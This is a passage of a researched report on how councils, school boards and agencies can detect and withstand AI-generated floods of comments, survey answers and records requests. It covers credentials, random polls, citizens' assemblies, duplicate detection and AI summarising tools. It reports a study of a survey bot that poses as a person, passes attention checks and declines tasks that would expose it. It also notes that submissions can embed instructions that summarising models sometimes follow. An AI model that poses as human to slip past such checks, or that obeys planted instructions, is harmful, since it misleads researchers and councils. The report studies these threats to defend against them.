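The company's privacy chief at the time, Damien Kieran, told Biometric Update that the German decision concerned old methods. World now encrypts the iris codes, splits them into three pieces and deletes them from its own systems. This addresses some of the storage concerns. But the objections in Kenya and Brazil were mainly about consent, because World had offered people money for their scans, and better encryption doesn't fix that. A council that required a World ID to count a resident's input would also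 have a consent problem, because residents can't go to a different council.

### Public bodies that have tried it

Barcelona has probably come closest to making this possible. In a pilot for DECODE, a European research project, people signed petitions on the city's participation platform, Decidim. An outside issuer checked each person and loaded a signed credential into an app on their phone, and the platform never saw their identity, according to U4SSC's *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*. DECODE (2019) reported that the pilot met its technical aims and reached more than 200 people, but that count includes those who took part face to face, so fewer may have signed a petition. It added that more than 100 other platforms built on the same software could use the feature. The pilot is good evidence that the method works, but very little evidence of whether a town would use it. Nobody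 had a reason to attack the pilot, so it also didn't show how well the method would withstand a motivated attacker.

Switzerland has a stronger reason to want this, because citizens there can force a national vote by collecting signatures. A hackathon team proposed that each commune issue voters a pseudonymous digital proof that they are on the roll, which they would use to sign from 2027, according to slides from the Swiss Federal Chancellery. The proposal is a concept, not a government decision. The canton of St. Gallen chose a simpler method for its pilot, due to start in spring 2026. Its platform compares each signature with the electoral register, Swissinfo reports. This prevents repeat signatures, but the canton's system can identify who signed.

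### What a valid tag doesn't prove

A valid tag shows that somebody holds the secret of a person who once enrolled, and that nobody has yet used it in this consultation. This is strong evidence that the commenter is unique and fair evidence that they are human. It is no evidence of who they are, because the holder can sign the comment with any name. A council should therefore publish these comments without names, or mark the names as unchecked.

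Whether a credential shows that someone is eligible to comment depends on who issued it. A credential that the county issues only to people on its electoral roll shows that the holder lives there, at least until they move away, while a World ID doesn't show where anyone lives. Adler and colleagues say a holder could also combine a personhood credential with a separate one for their address. But each added fact reduces the number of people the commenter could be. A World ID holder is one of 18 million people, but one who also proves that she lives in that town of 20,000 is one of about 58. The group may be even smaller for parents at a village school.

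The proof does not concern the text, so Ellis could paste in a letter she has never read and the tag would still be valid.

### Buying, borrowing and lending a voice

Someone who wants to submit many comments under different identities can pay real people to use their credentials. The cost is roughly the price of one credential times the number of comments. Porcelli cites research on a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for people, including credential fraud and getting past authentication, at a median of $25. In Kenya, World gave people tokens worth about 8,000 shillings, or roughly $60, for a scan. Neither figure is the price of a comment to a council, but they give a plausible range.

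| Price of one credential | 50 voices | 500 voices | 20,000 voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $250 | $2,500 | $100,000 |
| $25 | $1,250 | $12,500 | $500,000 |
| $60 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $1.2 million |

Getting 20,000 submissions past an address limit, a CAPTCHA and email confirmation costs under $200, so even the lowest price here would make a flood on the South Coast scale about 500 times more expensive. Proof of personhood protects a small consultation much less. If 40 neighbours have objected to a block of flats, a developer's supporter could outnumber them by buying 50 submissions for about a consultant's daily fee.

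The simple model also leaves out several things that change the price. If a council accepts three issuers, each person can hold three credentials, so a buyer may need only a third as many people. A seller who hands over the secret itself, instead of a single comment, lets the buyer comment in every consultation until the credential expires. Over ten consultations, a $25 payment works out to $2.50 each. But if only residents can enrol, the buyer has to find sellers in one town. Buying comments from 500 of 5,000 enrolled residents means recruiting one in ten, and somebody would surely tell the council or the local paper.

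Idena, a network that did not rely on vouching, tested all its members at the same moment to show that each was a different person. Real people passed the tests. But according to research that Porcelli cites, 23 entities controlled at least 40 percent of the network's accounts by May 2022, and at best they paid the people whose keys they used.

Coercion may be harder to deal with than sale. A landlord could ask tenants to comment while he watches, or a son could use the phone he manages for his mother. A voting booth protects people partly because nobody can prove afterwards how they voted, but the holder of a tag can recompute it to show a buyer or a bully which comment is hers.

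Short expiry dates and repeated checks make credentials harder to trade. Most of the other remedies are only proposals. One design would make selling risky by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret. In an interview study with 23 people, also called *Personhood Credentials* (2025), participants suggested regular biometric checks, time-limited credentials and government supervision of issuers. Regular biometric checks would probably work, but few people will repeat an eye scan to comment on a local issue such as a bus lane.

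Most of these schemes have no rule against lending a credential to an AI agent. Porcelli's design deliberately allows it, and no party can tell a person from a program that acts for them. *Prevent Double Human*, by signumgc, reports that in March 2026 World announced AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents. World's new tools for banks also include agent verification, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. Adler and colleagues see delegation as a benefit, because a service can block the person behind an agent that misbehaves without learning who they are.

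This would only partly help a council. The resident who sent 500 emails about one housing scheme would be limited to one comment, however many agents he ran. But an agent with a standing instruction to oppose all new housing could file one valid objection to every application in the county, each with a new tag, and the council couldn't tell that they came from the same person.

### The main objections

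These schemes exclude people without a suitable phone, and those that rely on government documents also exclude people without such documents. Porcelli says a European wallet scheme would exclude residents from outside the EU who have no wallet identity. Adler and colleagues argue that several kinds of issuer can cover one another's gaps, and that nearly everyone has a fingerprint or an iris. They are right, but their solution sends the people with the least reason to trust officials to biometric companies. It would be better to keep the credential optional and offer everyone else a paper alternative.

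Issuers would also gain a lot of power. A state that can revoke an identity document can stop a critic from renewing a credential, though in Porcelli's design the existing tokens would last until they expire. An issuer can also create credentials for people who don't exist, and the anonymity that protects residents would hide the fakes. A council that issues credentials for its own consultations would therefore have a serious conflict of interest. Adler and colleagues recommend audits and more than one issuer. A council could also have the county clerk issue the credentials and publish how many exist, so that anybody can compare the number with the electoral roll. But adding issuers lets each person get more credentials, which weakens the limit on how many times one person can be counted.

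If the issuer never recorded which key was Ellis's, it can't cancel that key when she loses her phone. It can refuse her a new key, which stops her from taking part, or give her a second, which lets anyone who falsely claims to have lost a phone submit as two people. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes and short expiry dates. If credentials last three months, Ellis would wait at most three months for a new one, but she could still miss a 21-day planning consultation.

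The hardest objection to answer is that credentials could normalise checks. Once some comments have a "verified person" label, officials may discount the rest, and residents may come to expect a check before they speak to anyone in government. The usual reply is that without personhood credentials, institutions under attack will demand passports. That is a good argument where a passport check is the alternative, as it may be for petitions with legal force. But most councils ask commenters only for a name, so a credential would add a new hurdle there, even if it is more private than a passport check.

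### Could a small body use it now?

Most councils and school boards have no practical way to confirm that people are real and unique without identifying them. World ID works today, but hardly anyone in an ordinary town has one. The European wallets can't yet limit a person to one pseudonym, and most countries haven't delivered them. The Barcelona software would need an issuer, an app and somebody to maintain both. A large city or a national petitions office could reasonably run a trial.

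A small body can get much of the benefit on paper, though. The county clerk prints random codes, seals each one in an identical envelope and shuffles them. Residents come to the library, where staff tick their names off the roll and let them take any envelope from the box. Each code works once, for one consultation. The council can tell that every comment with a code came from a different resident's envelope, but not whose. At the earlier estimate of five minutes per person, 400 residents would cost about $1,300 in staff time. The clerk should publish the number of envelopes taken. The box should also open well before comments are due, because if only two people collect a code on a Tuesday and two comments arrive that evening, it is easy to guess who wrote them. Residents can still sell their codes or give them away, as they could with the digital version.

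## Can a random sample of residents replace counting comments?

Paper codes, passports and bot tests all deal with submissions that somebody chose to send. A public body can also draw residents at random and ask for their views. It then knows whom it asked, so an attacker gains nothing by sending thousands of extra messages.

Suppose a town of 20,000 people consults on closing part of its main street to cars. It receives 300 genuine comments, 60 percent in favour. An opponent then uses AI to write 600 comments against the plan under invented names, and support falls to 180 out of 900 comments, or 20 percent. If the council had instead surveyed 400 randomly chosen residents, the 600 comments would not have affected the result.

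A random sample has an error of its own, but the council can calculate how big it is likely to be. For a sample of n people, the 95 percent margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

A random sample of 400 people has a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. If 60 percent of a town supports a closure, about 19 samples in 20 will show support of between 55 and 65 percent. The size of the town hardly matters. But these figures hold only if the people who answer resemble the people who don't.

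### Who speaks at meetings now

The 300 genuine comments don't meet that condition either, because their writers volunteered. The best evidence on how volunteers differ from everyone else is *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026), the study of 115 California cities that Sanchez cites. Martin and Venugopal collected recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings from 2015 to 2024. Software transcribed about 75,000 hours of audio and told the voices apart, and a language model picked out the names, which speakers usually give before they begin. Martin and Venugopal then looked up the names in voter and property records.

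About one in 1,000 registered voters speaks at a council meeting in a given year. These speakers differ from other registered voters in every respect the study measured.

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| White and not Hispanic | 62 percent | 46 percent |
| Women | 48 percent | 53 percent |
| Democrats | 54 percent | 48 percent |
| Homeowners | 74 percent | 70 percent |

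The 27 percent of speakers who appeared more than once accounted for 62 percent of all appearances, and half of those repeat speakers spoke at six meetings or more.

Martin and Venugopal found a voter record for only about 70 percent of the names, so people who aren't registered to vote are largely missing. Registered voters tend to be older and whiter than residents overall, so the true gaps are probably wider than the table shows. The smallest city in the study has about 31,000 people, so the findings may not hold for villages.

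Making it easier to speak doesn't seem to change who speaks very much. During the pandemic, 96 of the cities let people comment live by video or telephone, and 61 of them later stopped. Martin and Venugopal compared cities that had stopped with cities that hadn't yet, and found that ending remote comment reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who spoke.

Mike Squire, who runs community engagement for Dayton, Ohio, described the same problem in Route Fifty's *How Dayton’s citizens’ assembly showed a new path for community engagement* (2026). He said he has "1,000 or so best friends" in a city of 140,000 and doesn't necessarily hear from the rest.

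### A random poll by post

The simplest way to hear from residents who don't comment is a short poll. The council picks 2,000 addresses at random and mails each one a question and a one-time code. Residents reply online or on a prepaid card, giving the code either way. If one person in five replies, the council gets 400 answers. At $1 a letter, with one reminder to every address, printing and postage cost about $4,000.

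The codes make the poll hard to flood. If each has eight characters drawn from 32 letters and digits, a guess has about one chance in 550 million of matching one of the 2,000 valid codes. An attacker would have to get real codes from among the 1,600 people who didn't reply. If the poll stood at 240 to 160, the attacker would need 80 of those codes to tie it. Only about one resident in 12 has an unused code, so the attacker would have to approach roughly 1,000 people without anyone reporting it.

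Non-response is a bigger danger than fraud. Suppose the town is evenly split on a proposal, but 24 percent of the invited supporters reply and only 16 percent of the opponents. The poll will show 60 percent support, an error of twice the margin of error. Sending four times as many letters would narrow the margin but not correct the result.

The council can partly correct for uneven response rates by weighting. If renters are 40 percent of the town but only 20 percent of the replies, it counts each renter's answer twice and each owner's answer as three quarters of a reply. This helps only if the renters who replied think like the renters who didn't, so reminders matter as much here as in a sample check of commenters.

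A poll also records what people think before they know much about the question. Many of the 400 may never have considered where the delivery vans would go.

### Online panels and AI respondents

An online survey costs less than a postal one, but if anybody with the link can answer, it is no safer than a comment form. Commercial online panels are somewhat better because the panel company keeps track of its members, but those members are still volunteers who sign up to answer surveys for money.

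*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program built to answer online surveys as a person would. It took on an invented person's age, income and politics, remembered its earlier answers, and could imitate human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. It nearly always declined tasks so hard that completing them would raise suspicion, such as reciting the US Constitution. Completing a survey cost about five cents, and a typical survey pays respondents $1.50.

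Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. A council's open survey is much smaller, but its majorities may be larger. If 300 people answer and 60 percent are in favour, 61 fake responses against would reverse the majority, at a cost of about $3 if each response costs five cents.

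It is well established that the program can answer convincingly, but not that it could get into a real panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that it never had to join a panel, build up a believable history there and avoid the company's checks over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific, a panel company, and another used to advise it, but their point is fair. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. Westwood says in his draft that he released the analysis code and held back only the scripts that submit answers automatically, to prevent misuse.

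Field studies have found little AI use on good panels so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one in which a detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, compared with 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, thinks older scripted bots probably produced the flagged responses, because those responses were much worse than the answers AI chatbots gave to the same survey. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which Westwood says outsiders can't check.

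In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched Prolific workers' surveys to their ChatGPT histories, so they didn't need to run a detector on the text. The 408 workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, had agreed to share their histories. ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of 712,930 submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since most of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't collect. In all 60 cases where the chats showed that a study had banned AI, the workers still got paid.

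These studies are reassuring for researchers who buy answers from a well-run panel, but much less so for a council. The panel's workers wanted $1.50 and had no stake in the result, while someone trying to stop a housing scheme has a reason to send 61 answers. A public link also has none of the panel's account checks.

Westwood thinks polls that draw respondents from a list of addresses are probably immune to AI-generated answers. These polls do keep out invented people, but a resident with a genuine code can still let a chatbot choose the answers. In the Prolific data, 55 percent of AI-assisted submissions used AI on a personal question, such as one about an attitude or a preference.

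### How a deliberative sample works

*Deliberative sampling* gives randomly selected residents time and information to consider an issue. Organisers usually call this a civic assembly, a citizens' assembly or a citizens' jury. Fort Collins, a Colorado city of more than 170,000 people, held one in 2025 to decide what to do with the 164-acre site of a demolished football stadium.

1. **Lottery of addresses.** The city sent invitations to 15,000 randomly selected households, according to the City of Fort Collins' *Civic Assembly Recommendations* (2025).
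2. **Registration.** People who are willing to take part give details such as their age and whether they rent. The invitation should carry a one-time code so that only invited households can register.
3. **Stratified selection.** The organisers set a quota for each group, such as five of the 20 seats for people under 25. Software then finds combinations of volunteers that meet every quota at once, and a second lottery picks one of them.
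4. **Payment and support.** Members get money for their time and often help with childcare, translation or equipment. Otherwise only people with free weekends could accept.
5. **Briefing.** A committee chose nine presenters for the first weekend to explain the site's history and the competing views. Members also received reports on earlier public engagement, and later invited some of the presenters back for questions.
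6. **Discussion.** Facilitators led small groups and full sessions for 30 hours over two weekends.
7. **Recommendation.** The members wrote their own report and presented it to the council.

Stratified selection made a large difference in Fort Collins, because the people who volunteered weren't much like the city.

| | Residents | Volunteers | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 28 percent | 6 percent | 25 percent |
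| Renting their home | 43 percent | 34 percent | 40 percent |
| High school education or less | 21 percent | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 47 percent | 81 percent | 55 percent |

The percentages in the city's slides are consistent with a total of 263 volunteers, or less than 2 percent of the households invited. If that total is right, four of the roughly 13 volunteers with no more than a high school education got seats, compared with 11 of the roughly 213 with degrees. The quotas therefore gave the assembly the right number of people without degrees but drew them from a tiny group who were unusually willing to spend two weekends on land use. A graduate could also have cheated, since claiming to have no more than a high school education would have made a seat about six times as likely. Organisers should check at least some of the details that volunteers give.

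An assembly of 20 is also far too small to work as a poll, because its margin of error would be about 22 points. Its recommendations have value because the members heard the evidence and argued about it. If a town is evenly split, there is still about a 6 percent chance that at least 14 of 20 random residents start out on a given side, which is one reason to require a large majority. *Council OK's Civic Assembly Charter Recommendations for Voter Consideration* (lexingtonky.news, 2026) reports that an assembly of 36 in Lexington, Kentucky, set itself a threshold of 70 percent.

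### What public bodies did with the results

The Fort Collins assembly recommended a mix of natural habitat, trails and community space. The city council adopted a modified version in September 2025, according to New America's *The People's Plan for Hughes* (2025). A residents' group that wanted the whole site to become a nature reserve put a rival measure on the ballot. In November, more than two thirds of voters backed the assembly's plan, and the rival measure lost.

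The process cost $210,000, or about $10,500 for each of the 20 members, 19 of whom finished. The city paid $150,000 and private foundations paid the rest. These figures come from *Are Civic Assemblies the Answer to our Toughest Problems?* (Bowers, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a guide by six local officials. Venkatesh is the assistant city manager in Fort Collins, so the guide's praise for this case isn't independent evidence, but the election result is.

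Montrose, another Colorado community, has fewer than 50,000 residents and used an assembly to look for ways to provide more childcare. The organisers wrote to all of the roughly 20,000 households, and 222 people applied, or 1.1 percent. They chose 64 members and 24 alternates, but only 46 were still active at the end. The members met online in 90-minute sessions over 12 weeks and were paid up to $390 each. They limited themselves to actions the community could take without the government, so there was little for a council to adopt. The local recreation district passed a resolution in support.

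Energy and water companies have used similar methods when asking regulators to approve their prices. Hunter Water, a utility in New South Wales, Australia, says it picked 12,000 customers at random from its billing records and invited them by post to join a panel. A billing list is convenient, but it omits tenants whose landlords pay for the water. A majority of the panel recommended spending $5 million on saving water, including $4 million for fixing leaks. In Melbourne, Yarra Valley Water promised to pursue all ten of its jury's recommendations, eight in full and two with minor changes. Members of these panels had to put a price on what they wanted, which people filling in a comment form rarely have to do.

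School districts have long used juries, but rarely. In 1999 an 18-member jury examined what buildings the Chatfield Public Schools needed, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of such projects. Some Dutch schools now draw pupils, and sometimes staff, by lot to work on a problem. Mehr Demokratie's *Sortition goes to school* explains that the management agrees to accept any proposals that follow rules set in advance. A school board could do the same with parents, since it already has a list of them.

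### Cheaper versions

A small council can't spend $210,000 on one decision. Bowers and colleagues estimate that a smaller assembly costs tens of thousands of dollars. They recommend Panelot, a free tool for selecting members, which Montrose used. Most of the remaining cost is for facilitators, staff and the members' time, so shorter meetings and a narrower question save the most money.

A standing panel spreads the cost of recruitment over several decisions. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has commissioned a panel of more than 60 members, managed by a research company, to advise on what electricity networks may charge (Ofgem, 2026). Ofgem calls the members diverse, which doesn't mean they were randomly chosen. For an earlier question about how to recover network costs, it consulted a separate group of 54 consumers in two stages over about two months (Ofgem, 2025). Ostbelgien, a part of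 Belgium with about 80,000 residents, has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, according to Good Good Good's *To restore trust in government, this Belgian town opened a lottery*. Members of a standing panel gradually become insiders, so a council should replace perhaps a third of them by lottery each year.

AI can do some of the clerical work. Healthy Democracy's *Deschutes Civic Assembly on Youth Homelessness* reports that AI recorded the discussions at a 2024 assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, to find patterns in them and ways to run assemblies more efficiently. It isn't clear that this saved money. The members should approve any AI summary before it goes to the council. Otherwise the council will again receive machine-written text that no resident has approved.

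### Objections

It is normal for only 1 or 2 percent of the people invited to a citizens' assembly to accept. In Finland, almost 200 of 8,000 people volunteered for a national assembly on energy, according to the University of Turku's *Citizens’ Assembly on Energy*. Vilnius did better, with 731 positive replies to 13,000 invitations, or nearly 6 percent, according to demnext's *Notes from Vilnius’ first citizens’ assembly*. Quotas can correct the proportions of young people or renters, but not a general difference between people who like meetings and people who don't. Still, an assembly whose members match the city on age, income and housing is clearly more representative than the people who speak at council meetings. A public body can also ask the assembly's final question in a postal poll.

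**Whoever writes the briefing can steer the result.** A council could choose a leading question, invite only friendly experts or leave out an option it dislikes. In Montrose, staff from the organising charity reduced more than 60 community ideas to eight proposals before the members debated them. They may have done this fairly, but it gave them a lot of influence. Letting opponents pick some of the presenters reduces the risk, and Yarra Valley Water let both its stakeholders and the jury choose experts. The council should also publish every document the members receive. Lobbyists can also put pressure on 20 people more easily than on a whole town. The Fort Collins members said it was hard to hear some residents' assumptions about them.

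**A random sample can miss local knowledge.** Suppose 15 of the town's 20,000 residents know that a building site floods every winter. A random sample of 400 has about a 26 percent chance of including any of them, and an assembly of 20 has about a 1.5 percent chance. With an open comment period, only one of them has to write in, which is the strongest argument for keeping comments.

**A random sample may include few or none of the people most affected.** If 40 residents depend on the Mill Road bus stop, a sample of 400 will on average include fewer than one of them, and 45 percent of the time it will include none. The other residents may see the stop only as a cost. Organisers can reserve seats for those affected, as Montrose did for households with children. For its first assembly, on gun violence, Cambridge, Massachusetts, balanced its 40 members partly by whether they had experienced gun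 violence, according to the City of Cambridge's *City Announces Civic Assembly Members Following October 5 Lottery Selection* (2026). An assembly chosen this way no longer mirrors the city's population, and the organisers should say so.

**People have a right to speak without an invitation.** A council that heard only from 400 sampled residents would exclude the other 98 percent, and in many cases it would break the law, since it may have to consider every comment. Random sampling can therefore replace the tally of comments but not the comments. Fort Collins also paid residents called community guides to hold small conversations about the site, according to the Center for Public Deliberation's *2025 Hughes Civic Assembly Community Guides Report* (2025). Yarra Valley Water's jury read submissions from the public. An AI-written letter could reach such a jury, but only as an argument for the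 members to assess. Staff should give them a list of the separate points, without saying how many letters made each one.

**It takes too long.** The Fort Collins council approved the money in August 2024 and received the recommendations the following May, while an English planning consultation lasts three weeks. Bowers and colleagues advise against an assembly when the law largely dictates the answer, when the council has already made up its mind, or when one side can win only if the other loses. Dayton's assembly on a new public hospital ran into trouble because officials had underestimated how strongly people felt, and the city paused it until the autumn. Marjan Ehsassi, whose organisation promotes assemblies, told Route Fifty that they are meant for hard problems with trade-offs. Assemblies may suit decisions that leave room for compromise, such as making part of a stadium site a nature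 reserve, but not yes-or-no decisions such as whether to license a nightclub.

### Putting the question on the ballot

A ballot goes further than any sample by asking every registered voter, and Sanchez considers it probably the most verified form of public comment. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and, according to unofficial results that Sanchez reports, limited development in 40 of them. In a September count, 31 of 38 of these measures had qualified through citizens' petitions, which suggests that many residents didn't expect to be heard through the ordinary process.

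Voters also resemble the wider population more closely than speakers do. Non-Hispanic white people were over-represented by 16 percentage points among speakers in the California study, but by only 7 points among US voters in 2022 and 4 points in 2020. The comparison is rough, because the voting figures are national and use all adult citizens as the baseline.

But a school board that uses a ballot to hear from parents and pupils would miss non-citizens and most teenagers. Elections also come too rarely for most decisions, and a campaign can spend months trying to persuade voters with AI-written material. The count proves that real people voted, but they may not have understood the measure.

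A yes-or-no vote also can't settle details, so somebody has to write them into the question first. Grove City, Ohio, asked voters whether large projects should need a public vote, and 55 percent said yes. The measure defined "large" with thresholds such as 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters could accept or reject these thresholds but not change them.

An assembly can do this drafting. In Lexington, the 36 members approved three changes to the city's charter, the document that sets out how it is governed, each with 84 to 88 percent of the votes. A council committee then advanced them towards the November ballot. In Fort Collins, the assembly worked out the compromise, and voters chose it over a simpler alternative. But settling the future of that one site took two public votes and an assembly over four years, so most councils could do this only for their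 largest disputes.

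## What can a small staff do when a flood arrives?

As town clerk of Panton, Vermont (population 660), Kyle Rowe handled budgets, vendor payments, tax disputes and public records requests. The data company SmartProcure used to send the town about one request a year. It then began sending one every quarter, and other companies started asking for more specific records at least monthly, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). Such companies turn public records into sales leads, and AI has made investors more interested in the business. SmartProcure and a rival, Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year.

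### How much work one office can do

Many small towns divide the work as Panton did. A witness told the Maine Legislature that the person who answers records requests may also be the clerk, the treasurer or the code officer, "sometimes all three". The deadlines for answering, such as five working days in Illinois or 20 in Britain, stay the same when more requests arrive. A California appeal court decision now lets agencies take "months or years" to hand over records, according to Voice of San Diego's *A Big Public Records Bummer* (2026). This helps clerks but makes it harder for people who need the records soon.

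Schools were flooded with requests before AI did much of the writing. When schools became a political battleground a few years ago, one Arkansas district spent 400 staff hours on 100 requests that arrived over 90 days, an average of four hours each. Owatonna Public Schools in Minnesota spent 2,200 hours, more than one person's working year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI can quickly, cheaply fix massive backlog*.

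Officials now blame AI for part of the rise in public records requests. Chautauqua County, New York, budgeted $105,982 for another paralegal in its law department, according to the Post-Journal's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). Requests to Ann Arbor, Michigan, rose from 581 in 2021 to 937 last year. Newsroom America also cites David Cuillier of the University of Florida, who concluded that at least 29 percent of the requests the US Department of Education received in July were written partly or wholly by AI.

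In England, the length of submissions has changed more strikingly than their number. Lawyers in Local Government says most complaints are now about ten times as long as before, and the longest one known runs to about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Guardian. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5 percent above its previous peak. Schools also get long complaints, often with a confident but inaccurate account of the law. Senior teachers mainly have to deal with them, according to the law firm CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*.

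Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, examined 84 surges in submissions that officials or other credible observers had linked to AI. The submissions had become longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. In nearly all cases, people had used a chatbot to write the text and then sent it themselves. The sample can't show how common such surges are, and officials may notice long letters more easily than extra ones. But it suggests that many offices need help handling long submissions, which rate limits don't address.

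Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information has tried to deal with long appeals by accepting them, since April, only by post or through a web form that limits their length. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes a member of staff who feared that with very long appeals "you are at risk of missing something". Others worried about people who struggle with forms, and one pointed out that anyone can paste AI text into a form. Peters reports that some English councils are considering word limits or asking residents to explain the problem aloud. A ten-minute phone call may well be better for a resident who would otherwise send 200 pages.

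### Grouping letters by wording and by meaning

Software usually finds form letters by cutting each letter into overlapping runs of, say, three words. For each pair of letters, it divides the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. Suppose a campaign's template reads "Please keep the Mill Road bus stop because older residents need it to reach the clinic." One supporter changes a word, and another has a chatbot rewrite the sentence.

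| Letter | Runs shared with the template | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Please keep the Mill Road bus stop because disabled residents need it to reach the clinic." | 11 of 17 | 65 percent |
| "Pensioners on my street rely on the Mill Road stop for medical appointments, so I hope it stays." | 1 of 29 | 3 percent |

A program that groups letters sharing at least half their runs would catch the first and miss the second, although both make much the same point.

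Comparing every pair of letters is slow, since 20,000 letters make about 200 million pairs. A method called MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. It scrambles each run of words into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each letter. The chance that two letters have the same smallest number equals their overlap. If the software repeats this with 100 different scramblings, the template and the first letter will match about 65 times. The software can then sort letters by these numbers and compare only the likely matches. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used MinHash to group campaign letters in a collection of 42.3 million comments to US federal agencies.

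Software has to compare meanings to catch the second letter. A language model turns each letter into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and letters with similar meanings get similar lists. All three bus-stop letters would probably end up in one group, but so would a letter from a resident who had never heard of the campaign. Unlike shared wording, which is good evidence of a common source, shared meaning shows only that people raised the same point. When AI has varied the letters, the clerk can therefore list the arguments but can't tell from the text who organised them.

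*Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses litigation software to find near-duplicate comments. The software helped with a rule on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments. But IRS officials have used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because uploading the comments and setting up accounts can take longer than sorting them by hand. They also told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person, even when everybody makes the same point.

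The IRS has no policy for mass comments or AI-written comments, and no way to identify the AI-written ones. GAO recommended that it adopt procedures for both and still lists the recommendation as open. The evidence of harm is modest so far. Officials said that neither the digital asset rule nor a hydrogen tax credit rule with 29,989 comments fell much behind schedule, and that they had enough staff at the time. Town clerks usually don't have enough staff. If the IRS finds its own software too much trouble for most rules, a small council should probably start with a spreadsheet sorted by sender, subject line and time of arrival, and buy software only if that fails.

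### Letting AI read the responses

The UK government has funded trials in England of AI that sorts and summarises consultation responses. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built a tool called PlanAI, which picks out the parts of each response that concern a given policy and summarises them together. It summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a task that had taken staff 18.5 hours, according to the housing ministry (MHCLG) blog post *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026).

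Five more authorities then tried PlanAI and cut the time they spent by around 90 percent, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). One of them, Greenwich, had 3,000 comments and three months to process them. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 500 hours, slightly more than one officer works in three months.

The 90 percent figure applies only to the summarising, though. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool. Greenwich found that the tool had filed some comments under the wrong policies, and some early reports didn't show how many people had raised each issue. PlanAI seems to have no published accuracy score.

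Consult, a tool that the UK government built for its own consultations, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours for £240, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Two groups of experts also sorted responses for comparison. The F1 score measures agreement from 0 to 1, combining the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so the tool matched the experts at least as well as they matched one another.

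The government also says Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. That comparison favors the tool, because it had two chances to agree and each group had only one.

Experts spent 22 hours checking the water results, or less than two seconds per response, so they can't have checked them all. In an earlier Scottish consultation with about 2,000 responses, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check each response and left the themes unchanged for 60 percent of them, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page from the UK's technology department. At that pace, a clerk could check 3,000 responses in about 19 hours. But councils can't rely on Consult yet, because the department isn't taking on new consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027.

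The Scottish corrections hardly changed which themes ranked highest, which is reassuring for a body that wants to know what most people raised. But a council may have to consider the one letter that mentions a flooded field. If the tool files that letter under "general objections", the ranking stays the same and the council misses the flood. Single comments matter. Spangher and colleagues linked comments to provisions that agencies had added to their final rules, and estimated that 26 percent of those comments had supplied some of the wording.

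The legal position is unsettled too. IRS lawyers told GAO they would have to assess whether AI analysis meets the law on rulemaking, because officials must consider every unique comment, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The UK government expects to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, according to DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. A council that did this would risk a challenge from anyone whose point it overlooked. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies should keep a file on the purpose, tests and version of each AI system they use in a decision, and that courts should give more weight to agencies that audit their tools. This is only a proposal, but a clerk can keep such a file in a page or two.

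A submission can also include instructions for the summarising tool, such as to list that submission's objection first, and language models sometimes follow them.

Greater Cambridge has two good safeguards. It let people opt out of AI summaries, which about 5 percent did, and officers read those responses in the usual way. It also showed people a summary of their comment as they submitted it and let them correct the summary. This is especially useful because the commenter is the best judge of whether the summary is right.

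### What AI says about a proposal if nobody tells it what to say

Officials might also be tempted to ask a model what residents would think of a plan, and residents already ask chatbots what is wrong with plans. To test how closely such answers resemble real public comments, Spangher and colleagues gave several models proposed federal rules from 558 cases, asked how each rule should change, and compared the replies with what people had written at the time.

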